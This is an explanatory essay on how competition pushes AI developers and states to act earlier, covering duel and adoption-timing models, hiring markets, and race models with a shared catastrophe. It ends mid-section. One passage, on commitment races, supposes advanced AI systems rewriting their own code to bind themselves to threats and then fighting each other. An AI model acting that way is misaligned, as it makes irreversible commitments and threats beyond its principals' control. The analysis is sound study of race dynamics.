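# Competitive Pressure to Act Ever Earlier in AI Development Races

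## What racing, preemption and prevention mean

In an AI development race, companies or governments compete to be first to build or control more capable AI. This puts them under pressure to act early. They may release a system before they have finished testing it, or sabotage a rival's programme before it succeeds, even if they would all prefer to go slower.

A similar predicament arose in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. Sam Altman, who heads Anthropic's main rival OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both men said they were willing to wait, but neither could be certain that the other would. To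 address this, Amodei's plan starts by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, so they can verify that it keeps its safety commitments. A deal between the two companies would still not remove the pressure from Chinese competitors. According to Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

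### A worked example

In a simple game with two developers, each would rather wait than rush, but would lose badly if it were the only one to wait. "Strike" means any early move against the other developer, whether a hurried release or sabotage. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 3 |

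If the rival waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* on average and striking is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*. Waiting is at least as good as striking only if 10*p* is at least 3 + 5*p*, so *p* must be at least 0.6. A developer who puts the chance at 55 percent expects 5.5 from waiting and 5.75 from striking, and so strikes.

A developer that strikes gets at most 8, less than the 10 it gets if both wait, so its only reason to strike is fear that the other will. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both wait, and in the other, both strike. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

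The first-mover advantage is the extra gain from being first rather than second, here 8 against 0. As it grows, waiting requires more trust. If the payoff for striking first rises to 9, the required confidence that the rival will wait rises to 75 percent. Above 10, no amount of trust is enough, because striking now beats waiting whatever the rival does. Raising the payoff for waiting alone has the opposite effect. If the developer who waits alone gets 2 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance that the rival waits is enough.

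### Two reasons to act first

The developers in the example strike, if they do, because each believes that the other is about to. That is preemption. Economists use the word in a related sense, for a firm that moves early to deny a rival the first place in a market. Prevention means acting now against a rival who is no immediate danger but whom one expects to grow stronger. A state that sabotages an AI programme years from completion, because it fears what the owner could do afterwards, acts preventively. (In US AI politics "preemption" also means federal law overriding state law, which is a separate matter.)

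The political scientist Levy treats preventive war as one of several strategies that rest on "better-now-than-later" logic, and separates it from preemption, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, instead calls a war preemptive if the wrong it averts is certain to come, however distant the date. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, treats much of the distinction as a moral preference with little analysis behind it.

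Distinguishing the terms is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. A developer that was certain its rival would wait would have no reason to preempt. The same assurance does much less to discourage prevention, because the developer fears what its rival will do once it is stronger, and a promise about that is hard to believe (the commitment problem).

AI makes preemption and prevention harder to tell apart, since outsiders seldom know how close a programme is to success. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if AI could never deliver a disarming first strike, a state that thought its rival was on the verge of one might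 still act to stop it.

### What can move earlier

Rivals can bring forward three different kinds of action. One is building and deploying a product. For example, a company might shorten its tests and release in March instead of June. This doesn't involve attacking anyone, and the company can sometimes withdraw the product if it turns out to be faulty.

Another way to act early is to attack the rival, for example by cyber sabotage or by bombing a data centre. The attacker may strike sooner because it thinks its chance will soon be gone. An attack is also much harder to take back than a release.

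The remaining one is a commitment. A government might declare a red line, the point in a rival's progress at which it will attack, or a company might sign contracts that leave it no way to turn back. People hurry to do this because, as the economist Schelling (1980) showed, a firm commitment is equivalent to moving first in a game where they would otherwise move second. The other side must then adapt to it. If two rivals both see this, both may rush to bind themselves, and their commitments may conflict.

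In the worked example, the developers choose only whether to strike. In other models, they choose a date, which can move earlier.

### Reciprocal fear and the security dilemma

The classic account of how fear alone can start a fight comes from nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow as each side worried about the other's worries. The paper begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so.

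In Schelling's model, fears of surprise attack do not feed on each other without limit between calculating players. In one version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking even when it should not, for example through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent on both sides, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and choosing attack 0.4, so both choose peace, and further rounds of "he thinks we think" do not change their choice. If the chance is 80 percent on both sides, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and choosing attack 0.1, so both attack.

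The danger stays at its original level until one side's chance of attacking passes 50 percent. Above that, attack is certain. Even if only one side is above this limit, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. The developers in the worked example face the same kind of limit, at a 40 percent chance that the rival strikes.

Fears do compound under other assumptions. If fear makes people more likely to shoot, and each can see that the other is afraid, each makes the other more afraid. Schelling found that something similar can happen between rational players who rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, fewer misses mean more false alarms. A state that grows more afraid will usually accept weaker evidence that an attack is coming. This makes it more likely to strike by mistake,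 which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too. Companies that act on rumours about a competitor's next release face a similar trade-off, although their mistakes do far less harm.

In this model, a player can gain by making itself less able to surprise the other, or even by paying for the other's warning system. Schelling compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it. Evaluators who work inside an AI company and report on it would serve much the same purpose.

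The security dilemma is a broader idea, because it can arise even when no one is considering a surprise attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the term to describe how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off the trade of any other country with a coast. Similarly, AI capabilities that help a government find and fix weaknesses in its own networks can also help it break into someone else's.

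Jervis began with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they share a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing. The outcomes rank in the same order as the 10, 8, 3 and 0 in the worked example. Cooperation is harder for states than for hunters, because even a government that is content today cannot bind its successors.

They may also fail to see the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concludes in favour of building. It leaves out the case in which neither country builds.

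In Jervis's view, the severity of the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive a surprise can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island, could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding, but Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not. If the argument carries over to AI, the pressure to act early depends a good deal on how long a lead the front-runner has.

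### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

As of December 2026, the front-runners are American. In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, with Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI among the other US competitors. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists Chinese competitors including large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu.

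The US and Chinese governments stand behind the companies. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". Analysts disagree about whether the two countries are racing for the same thing.

The latest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best models whose weights anyone can download and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each one's score. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

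The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The comparison also leaves out Chinese models that cannot be downloaded, and US laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are mostly longer. 80,000 Hours puts China about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could reach nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the difference at about 3 percent, but that is a percentage of a score and can't be compared directly with a number of months. On Raschka's index, for example, Kimi trails the best closed model by about 8 percent in points and three months in time.

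All the estimates in months fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped a slowdown might provide. If the US can wait only as long as its lead lasts, the lead looks too short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to doubt that limit. Chinese developers progress faster by following closely behind US ones, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind by ChinaTalk's estimate, so a US slowdown would probably slow them as well. Qian asked people in Washington what lead would be enough and got no clear answer, which suggests that a larger measured gap might not, by itself, make anyone more willing to wait.

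### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, which can usefully correct intuition. In Schelling's model, fear did not spiral between calculating players as one might expect, though it did once he replaced them with nervous ones. But a model cannot show which kind of player runs an AI company or a government.

Strategic analysts reason about particular states and technologies, which brings them closer to the real case but makes their conclusions hard to check. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might be safer because the dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to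 cut corners on safety. No race to AGI has finished, so there is no outcome to test either claim against.

Psychologists can measure how individuals respond to threats, such as whether a threat already under way alarms them more than a future one. But governments and company boards decide in groups, and their procedures may weaken or strengthen such tendencies. Laboratory games and war games let researchers change one condition at a time, but their participants risk very little. When a language model plays a national leader, the result is mainly evidence about language models.

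Historical cases involve decisions with real stakes, and archives sometimes show what the decision-makers believed, as the railway memorandum does. But there are few cases, the technologies differed from AI in important ways, and a crisis in which both sides held back may leave fewer records than a war.

The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to interpret. A company that releases a model early may fear a competitor, need the revenue, or think the model is ready. The motives behind public statements are also unclear. Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes that some readers took it for marketing.

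## Timing models: why the moment of action moves earlier

When rivals choose when to act, and not just whether to act, waiting makes each more likely to succeed but risks letting the other act first. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, trace the theory of such games, whose standard example is a duel, to work at RAND between 1948 and 1952.

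### The duel

Two duellists, each with one bullet, start walking towards each other at time 0 and are face to face at time 1. A shot fired at time *t* hits with probability *t*. Whoever hits first wins.

If the guns are loud, a duellist who hears the other miss can wait until time 1 and be sure of winning. Firing first at time *t* therefore wins with chance *t*, while letting the other fire first at that time wins with chance 1 − *t*. If the rival plans to fire at 0.8, firing at 0.79 wins 79 percent of the time, and waiting wins only 20 percent. The rival can work this out too and move to 0.78, and so on. The process stops at 1/2, where the two chances are equal, because at any earlier time each duellist would rather let the other shoot first.

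Duellists fire later when one of them is a weaker shot. In *Three Way Duels*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ha (2019) solves a case in which one duellist is short-sighted and hits only with chance *t*² at time *t*. Both then wait until about *t* = 0.62. The better shot can wait because the other poses little threat early on, and the weaker one gains nothing by firing sooner.

With silenced guns, neither duellist learns that the other has missed, and firing at 1/2 no longer works. A rival who expects a shot at 1/2 can fire just before it, winning about half the time, losing about a quarter of the time and otherwise drawing. Since a rival can undercut any predictable time, each duellist has to choose a time at random. In the solution, neither fires before 1/3. From then on, the probability density of firing at time *t* is 1/(4*t*³), so earlier moments are much more likely than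 later ones.

The earliest shot comes sooner in a silent duel than in a loud one because a miss does less harm. Yanovskaya's encyclopedia entry *Duel* gives the general formula. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, firing first is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is one's own chance of hitting and *q* is the rival's chance with the later shot. In the loud duel, a rival who has heard a miss waits for a certain hit, so *q* is 1 and firing first breaks even at *p* = 1/2. In the silent duel, the rival fires when it would have fired anyway and hits half the time on average, so *q* is 1/2 and firing first breaks even at *p* = 1/3.

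The average firing time is still 1/2. If it were earlier, a duellist could gain an advantage by waiting until time 1 and winning whenever the other had already missed. Equal opponents can't have such an advantage over each other, so the other must hit half the time. Some shots therefore come late to balance the early ones, but each duellist fires before 1/2 in five cases out of eight, and the first of the two shots comes at about 0.42 on average.

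The earliest shot comes sooner when there are more competitors. In Alpern and Howard's version, each player fires at a separate target, and whoever hits from the greatest distance wins the prize. They interpret this as a research tournament in which entrants choose how hard a problem to attempt. If the players share the prize when everyone misses, the earliest shot comes when the chance of a hit is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* players, which is a third for two players and a seventh for six. If nobody gets anything when everyone misses, two players wait until the chance is about 0.41.

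Players may also have no time to wait if a contest starts late. In Ha's model of a silent duel that opens at close range, each duellist fires immediately with a probability of about 86 percent if the chance of a hit is already 0.45, and both always do if it is above 0.5. Governments that ignore a rival's AI programme until it is well advanced could also find that they have to act immediately.

### Adopting a new technology

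Unlike opponents in a duel, two companies that adopt a technology can both profit, but they may still hurry. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard model, in which two firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt pays more but earns extra profit until the other follows.

*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates the model by comparing the value of being first with the value of being second at each date. At the start, the technology is so expensive that being second is better, but later being first is better. A firm that was certain to be first would adopt when that position is worth most. A firm with a rival can't wait that long, because the rival would adopt slightly earlier, and the firm would then want to go earlier still. This continues until being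 first is worth no more than being second. One firm adopts at that point, and the other waits for the cost to fall further.

Competition eliminates the advantage of going first, so both firms end up with only what the second one gets. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that this equality holds for two firms but not generally for more. It also depends on the firms being able to watch and respond to each other. In an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, firms fix their adoption dates in advance, and the first adopter keeps an advantage.

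The same reasoning gives a deployment date for a simple AI race. Suppose that a system deployed in month *t* works with chance *t*/12. The first developer to deploy gets 100 if its system works and nothing if it fails, and the other gets 20 either way. A developer with no rival waits until month 12 and gets 100. With a rival, waiting that long is a mistake, because deploying just before month 12 is worth almost 100 and being second is worth 20. Each developer tries to deploy before the other until 100*t*/12 equals 20, at month 2.4, when the system has a one-in-five chance of working.

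Each developer now expects 20. If they had waited until month 12 and tossed a coin to decide who deployed, each would have expected 60.

The developers might agree to wait, but the agreement becomes harder to keep as the systems improve. In month 6, deploying is worth 50. Waiting another month raises that to 58.3, but a developer whose rival deploys in the meantime gets only 20. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the rival deploying that month is below about 22 percent. By month 10 the limit has fallen to about 12 percent, because a developer has more to lose and the monthly gain is the same. Steg gives the general rule using the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the rival moves, given that it has not moved yet. The highest hazard rate at which waiting is still worthwhile is how fast the value of moving first is rising, divided by the difference in value between moving first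 and moving second.

The example gives each developer only one chance to act, so it fits an ordinary product release less well than an attack or a release that would settle the race permanently.

### Reasons to wait

Being first is not always an advantage. If copying is cheap and pioneering is expensive, each firm may hold back, hoping the other will bear the cost. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) describes how economists usually divide timing games into those with a first-mover advantage, which produce preemption, and those with a second-mover advantage, which produce a waiting contest.

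Fudenberg and Tirole found that even with a first-mover advantage, both firms adopting late is also an equilibrium if the gain from preempting is small enough. Late joint adoption must be worth more to each firm than being first at any earlier date. Neither firm then has a reason to adopt earlier, as long as it trusts the other to wait.

Uncertainty is another reason for delay. A firm that can't undo an investment gains from waiting for news, because it can drop the plan if the news is bad. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) applied this idea to two firms that can each pay to start work towards the same patent. The patent's value changes randomly, and a firm that has started makes its discovery at a random time.

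A firm without a rival waits until the patent is worth well over the break-even value. With a 5 percent interest rate, no expected growth and 20 percent annual volatility, Weeds' formula puts the threshold at 1.86 times break-even. If volatility doubles to 40 percent, the threshold rises to 3.3 times break-even.

If the first firm to invest were certain to win everything, a rival would remove this value of waiting, and both firms would invest as soon as they expected any profit. But in Weeds' model, the first to invest gets only a head start, and the second may still make the discovery. The second firm usually responds sooner because the leader's success would end its chance. Depending on the model's parameters, either one firm invests early or both wait longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares the joint delay to a long-distance race, in which the runners stay in a pack until someone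 breaks away near the end.

An AI developer's incentive to invest first therefore depends heavily on how fast its rivals react. A company that expects rivals to match a large investment within weeks gains little by making it first, and may set off a race it would rather postpone. It has more reason to go first if it expects a lead of a year.

Secrecy about progress also slows the shift to earlier dates. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve in random steps, with each firm seeing only its own progress. A firm applies for a patent once its invention is good enough, but that standard falls over time because each firm increasingly fears that the other is about to finish.

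When the firms can see each other's progress, the race ends sooner. A firm that sees its rival getting close will patent a less developed invention. The rival expects this and lowers its own standard, which leads the first firm to lower its standard again. Hopenhayn and Squintani contrast the slow decline in standards under secrecy with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either adding a dollar to the other's account or taking their own money and ending the game. In theory the first player ends it immediately, although people in laboratory experiments usually don't.

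Duellists in the silent duel hide whether they have already fired, while Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms hide how close they are to being ready. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between their result and the silent duel, where secrecy brought the earliest shot forward. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan might reveal both kinds of information about an AI company. Learning that a company is keeping its promises should reassure a competitor, while learning that it is close to a breakthrough could alarm it. An agreement might therefore work better if evaluators reported breaches but not progress.

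### Hiring markets that moved earlier

Hiring dates for new professionals have moved earlier, much as these models predict. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) describes several dozen markets, from those for hospital doctors and law clerks to the one that matches college football teams with end-of-season games. In many of them, people had struggled to keep to a common date.

American hospitals once recruited interns near the end of medical school. Each hospital could get better candidates by making offers slightly earlier than the others, and by the mid-1940s some were hiring students about two years in advance. That early, hospitals had little idea who would become a good doctor, and students had to choose before they knew which kind of medicine they liked.

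In 1945, medical schools agreed to withhold students' records and references until a set date. Hiring stopped moving earlier, but hospitals began to compete by giving students less time to answer offers. Within about five years, the time allowed fell from ten days to roughly half a day.

The solution was a central clearing house, which opened in the early 1950s. Students and hospitals each submit a ranking, and the clearing house matches them so that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they received. No pair can therefore both gain from a private deal afterward. Some British regions set up clearing houses whose matches lacked this property, and several collapsed when people went back to arranging jobs early. US federal judges, who hire law students as clerks, had no clearing house. They repeatedly agreed on a date to start hiring, but some kept hiring earlier.

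These markets are good evidence that dates can move earlier without anyone wanting them to. But the participants hired every year and could learn from their mistakes, and a central body could handle all the offers. AI companies have no equivalent. If they agreed only on a date before which nobody would release a new model, they might compete harder in ways the agreement didn't cover, as the hospitals did.

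### Commitment races

When the early action is a commitment, hurrying can mean acting before thinking. Kokotajlo (2019), an AI researcher, argues in the post *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could make this mistake. The argument concerns "consequentialists", defined narrowly as agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. This gives whoever commits first the advantage that Schelling described.

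The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Moving "first" here depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not strictly on clock time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment will adapt to it, so it does better to commit before finding out. It also does better to commit before thinking hard about what the rival is likely to do, because a good enough prediction would lead it to adapt in the same way. Each agent therefore gains by committing sooner, even though they would all benefit if they learnt more before committing.

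Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair split, so a demand that looks reasonable to one looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war neither wanted.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a binding promise more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and that it might care less about its reputation. People also threaten and fight more where no authority restrains them. In the post, he claims only that the stakes justify more thought, not that disaster is likely.

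Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $10, and one has committed to demanding $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, they can accept with a probability of slightly less than five in six. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so committing to it, however early, is no better than asking for $5. Under this policy, a demand for $6 leaves both players with nothing about one time in six, but agents who can foresee the policy have no reason to make that demand.

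Kokotajlo largely agreed that a sound agent would behave like this, and said it would not be a consequentialist in the post's narrow sense. The remaining worry was about the systems people will actually build. Textbook theories of rational choice mostly recommend the best response to whatever the other side has done, which means giving in. An AI might absorb those theories early and bind itself before it learnt better.

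Yudkowsky's policy also cannot deter an agent that has already bound itself to fight anyone who refuses its demand. And if two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair, each may believe it is the one resisting exploitation.

Later proposals try to make it safe to think first. Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could begin with one modest commitment not to consider what hostile agents might do until it has worked out a good approach to bargaining. It could then think for longer without learning what would make it give in. Another proposal is to leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable systems, but to prepare "safe Pareto improvements" now. These are changes that leave every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they later choose. For example, rivals might arrange that if their negotiations fail, they will settle the matter in a less destructive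 way than carrying out their threats.

These arguments are not based on experiments, and they apply less well to today's rivals because companies and governments can rarely make commitments they can't reverse. A president who declares a red line can ignore it later, and other governments know that. The arguments would apply better to AI systems that could verify each other's commitments by inspecting their code.

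### What stops the shift to earlier dates

In the AI example, the race stops at month 2.4 because coming second is worth 20. Changing the payoffs moves the date, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | First deployment |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 2.4 |
| The first developer gets 200 if its system works | Month 1.2 |
| The second developer gets nothing | Month 0 |
| The second developer gets 50 | Month 6 |
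| The first developer loses 30 if its system fails | Month 4.6 |
| The second developer gets 100 if the first one's system fails | Month 6.7 |

The first deployment moves all the way to the start of the race only if the second developer gets nothing. People who describe AGI as a prize that one side wins outright are therefore describing the conditions for the fastest possible race, whether or not they are right about the technology. Anything that improves the second developer's outcome, such as a share of the winner's profits or the ability to catch up quickly by distillation, delays the first deployment.

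A loss from failure slows the developers only if it falls more heavily on the one that deploys. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a loss that falls equally on both developers lowers the value of being first and of being second by the same amount, so the deployment date does not change.

An enforced date can also stop the shift, but only if developers don't gain by breaking the rule. Suppose the two developers may not deploy before month 9, and each then has an even chance of being first. Being first is worth 75 at that point and being second is worth 20, so each expects 47.5 from obeying. Deploying a day early is worth almost 75. A penalty of 27.5 is enough to deter this if the developer is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the penalty has to be 55.

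## Race models with a disaster that hits everyone

In the example above, a developer that loses money when its own system fails waits longer before deploying it. But the accidents that worry AI researchers most, such as losing control of a very capable system, would also hurt the developers that had held back. Economists disagree about whether fear of such a catastrophe slows a race. Their models differ in how much one developer's rushing adds to the danger, and in what its rivals do if it waits.

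### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presented one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

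Suppose two teams are bitter enemies. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and neither knows its own level or the other's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, because beyond that point the lower chance of winning outweighs the better chance of success after a win. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. With *n* teams the safety level is 1/*n*, so five teams face an 80 percent chance of disaster. Less enmity raises the safety level. If two teams each value the other's success half as much as their own, both choose full safety.

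More information can make disaster more likely. If everyone's capability is public, the weaker team will give up almost all its safety to win, so the stronger team can keep only a safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Two random capability levels are a third apart on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, up from 50 percent when neither team knows anything about capabilities.

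Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the older model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. If luck matters more, a team gains less by cutting corners on safety. When states reveal their capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut corners. Public information is more dangerous than secrecy in very decisive races, but often safer in less decisive ones.

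Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In their model, the more the losers' systems can contribute to a disaster, the higher the overall risk, because teams that are behind tend to take fewer precautions and each team relies on the others to be careful.

Teams that are behind do not always gamble. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if two rival states are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

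Armstrong and colleagues held the severity of the disaster constant, but it is easy to vary. If a disaster lowers the utility of each of the two uninformed enemies by an extra *D*, the safety level they choose rises from 0.5 to 0.5(1 + *D*), up to the maximum of 1. When *D* is 0.5, the chance of disaster halves to 25 percent. A team suffers the disaster even if it loses the race, but its own safety level determines how likely a disaster is if it wins, so a worse disaster gives it a reason to be more careful.

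### How the size of the disaster can cancel out

In Tan's model, by contrast, a shared loss leaves the deployment date unchanged, because the risk depends on when someone deploys, not on who does. In the deployment example from the previous section, a system deployed in month *t* works with probability *p* = *t*/12. Suppose each developer now loses *D* if the system fails, and the second developer gets its 20 only if the system works. The first developer's expected payoff is then 100*p* − *D*(1 − *p*), and the second's is 20*p* − *D*(1 − *p*).

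The catastrophe term is the same for both positions, so being first is better by 80*p*, whatever the size of *D*. If nothing else lowered the first developer's payoff, someone would deploy almost immediately. If deploying lowers that payoff by 16, the two positions are equally good when 80*p* is 16, which happens at month 2.4 for any value of *D*.

With *D* at 100, a developer that deploys in month 2.4 expects to lose 76, and a developer still expects a loss from deploying until almost month 7. Tan calls the months in between the "suicide region", because competition drives a developer to deploy even though it expects to lose by it. With a larger *D*, the region starts at the same time but ends later. If *D* is 1,000, it lasts until month 11.

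Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that holds its missiles back stays safe as long as its enemy also holds back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan assumes that in the AI race, if one developer waits, its rival will deploy instead. If the two could rely on each other to wait, each would compare a loss of 76 with no loss, and *D* would matter a great deal.

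Each developer's fear that its rival will deploy is reasonable in this example because by month 12 the system is certain to work and both will want to deploy it. If the chance of success never rose above 50 percent, deploying would never be worthwhile with *D* at 100, and both developers waiting forever would also be an equilibrium.

A larger potential catastrophe can speed up the race in Tan's model if each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If a developer thinks its system is 10 percentage points more likely to work, going first gives it an extra benefit of 0.1*D*, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Developers who are more afraid of a catastrophe may therefore hurry more.

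Tan also predicts that small disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race. They might convince developers that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* has no effect on the date. This prediction is too strong if an accident also changes what developers believe about their systems. If an accident persuaded them that a system was only half as likely to work in any given month, the first deployment in the example would move from month 2.4 to month 4.8. Tan accepts that a warning shot could help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

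One such change is to make the deployer liable, because a cost that only the deployer bears does not cancel. Nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers put up the money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. When the second developer gets no share of the prize, the liability has to be 2*D*, because the deployer should count the harm to both sides. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin. But smaller sums also help, and in the example a liability of 100 for failure delays the first deployment to month 7.7.

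Another way to delay deployment is to share the prize. If the first developer got 72 and the second 48, instead of 100 and 20, the first deployment would move to month 8. A "windfall clause", an advance commitment to share exceptionally large profits from AI, could have this effect. With equal shares, neither developer would want to bear the cost of going first. Tan thinks too much delay is better than too little, because lost profits are recoverable and a global catastrophe may not be.

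Tan is less optimistic about verification alone. Verification would calm the race while both sides were far from success, but a developer that saw its rival about to win might still rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation.

### When restraint is stable

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that a large enough risk can hold a race back. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives.

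Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone wins three times out of four. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is below 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get less than 60, although they could have had 60 each by keeping to the baseline. If *c* is above 20, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline does better to do the same, so mutual restraint is stable. Abraham and colleagues describe this condition as the risk outweighing the first-mover advantage, but the cost only has to exceed the 20 that a country gains by improving its odds, not the full gap of 80 between first and second place.

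Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* is. In the right-hand column, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out, as *D* does in Tan's model. Both models therefore imply that a shared danger won't deter a country from racing if it is sure its rival already is. Tan believes that the AGI race has reached that point and that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins.

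Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Between rounds they earn ordinary returns from AI, which may be higher for a country that develops carefully. Suppose *c* is 10, so accelerating brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, restraint holds as long as the careful path earns about 1.1 more per round. At 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more. Agreements therefore become harder to keep as AGI gets closer, unless the countries come to see the danger as greater.

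### How far firms go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed. Each firm can respond to the other by stopping, which it can't undo. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology, and drops to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

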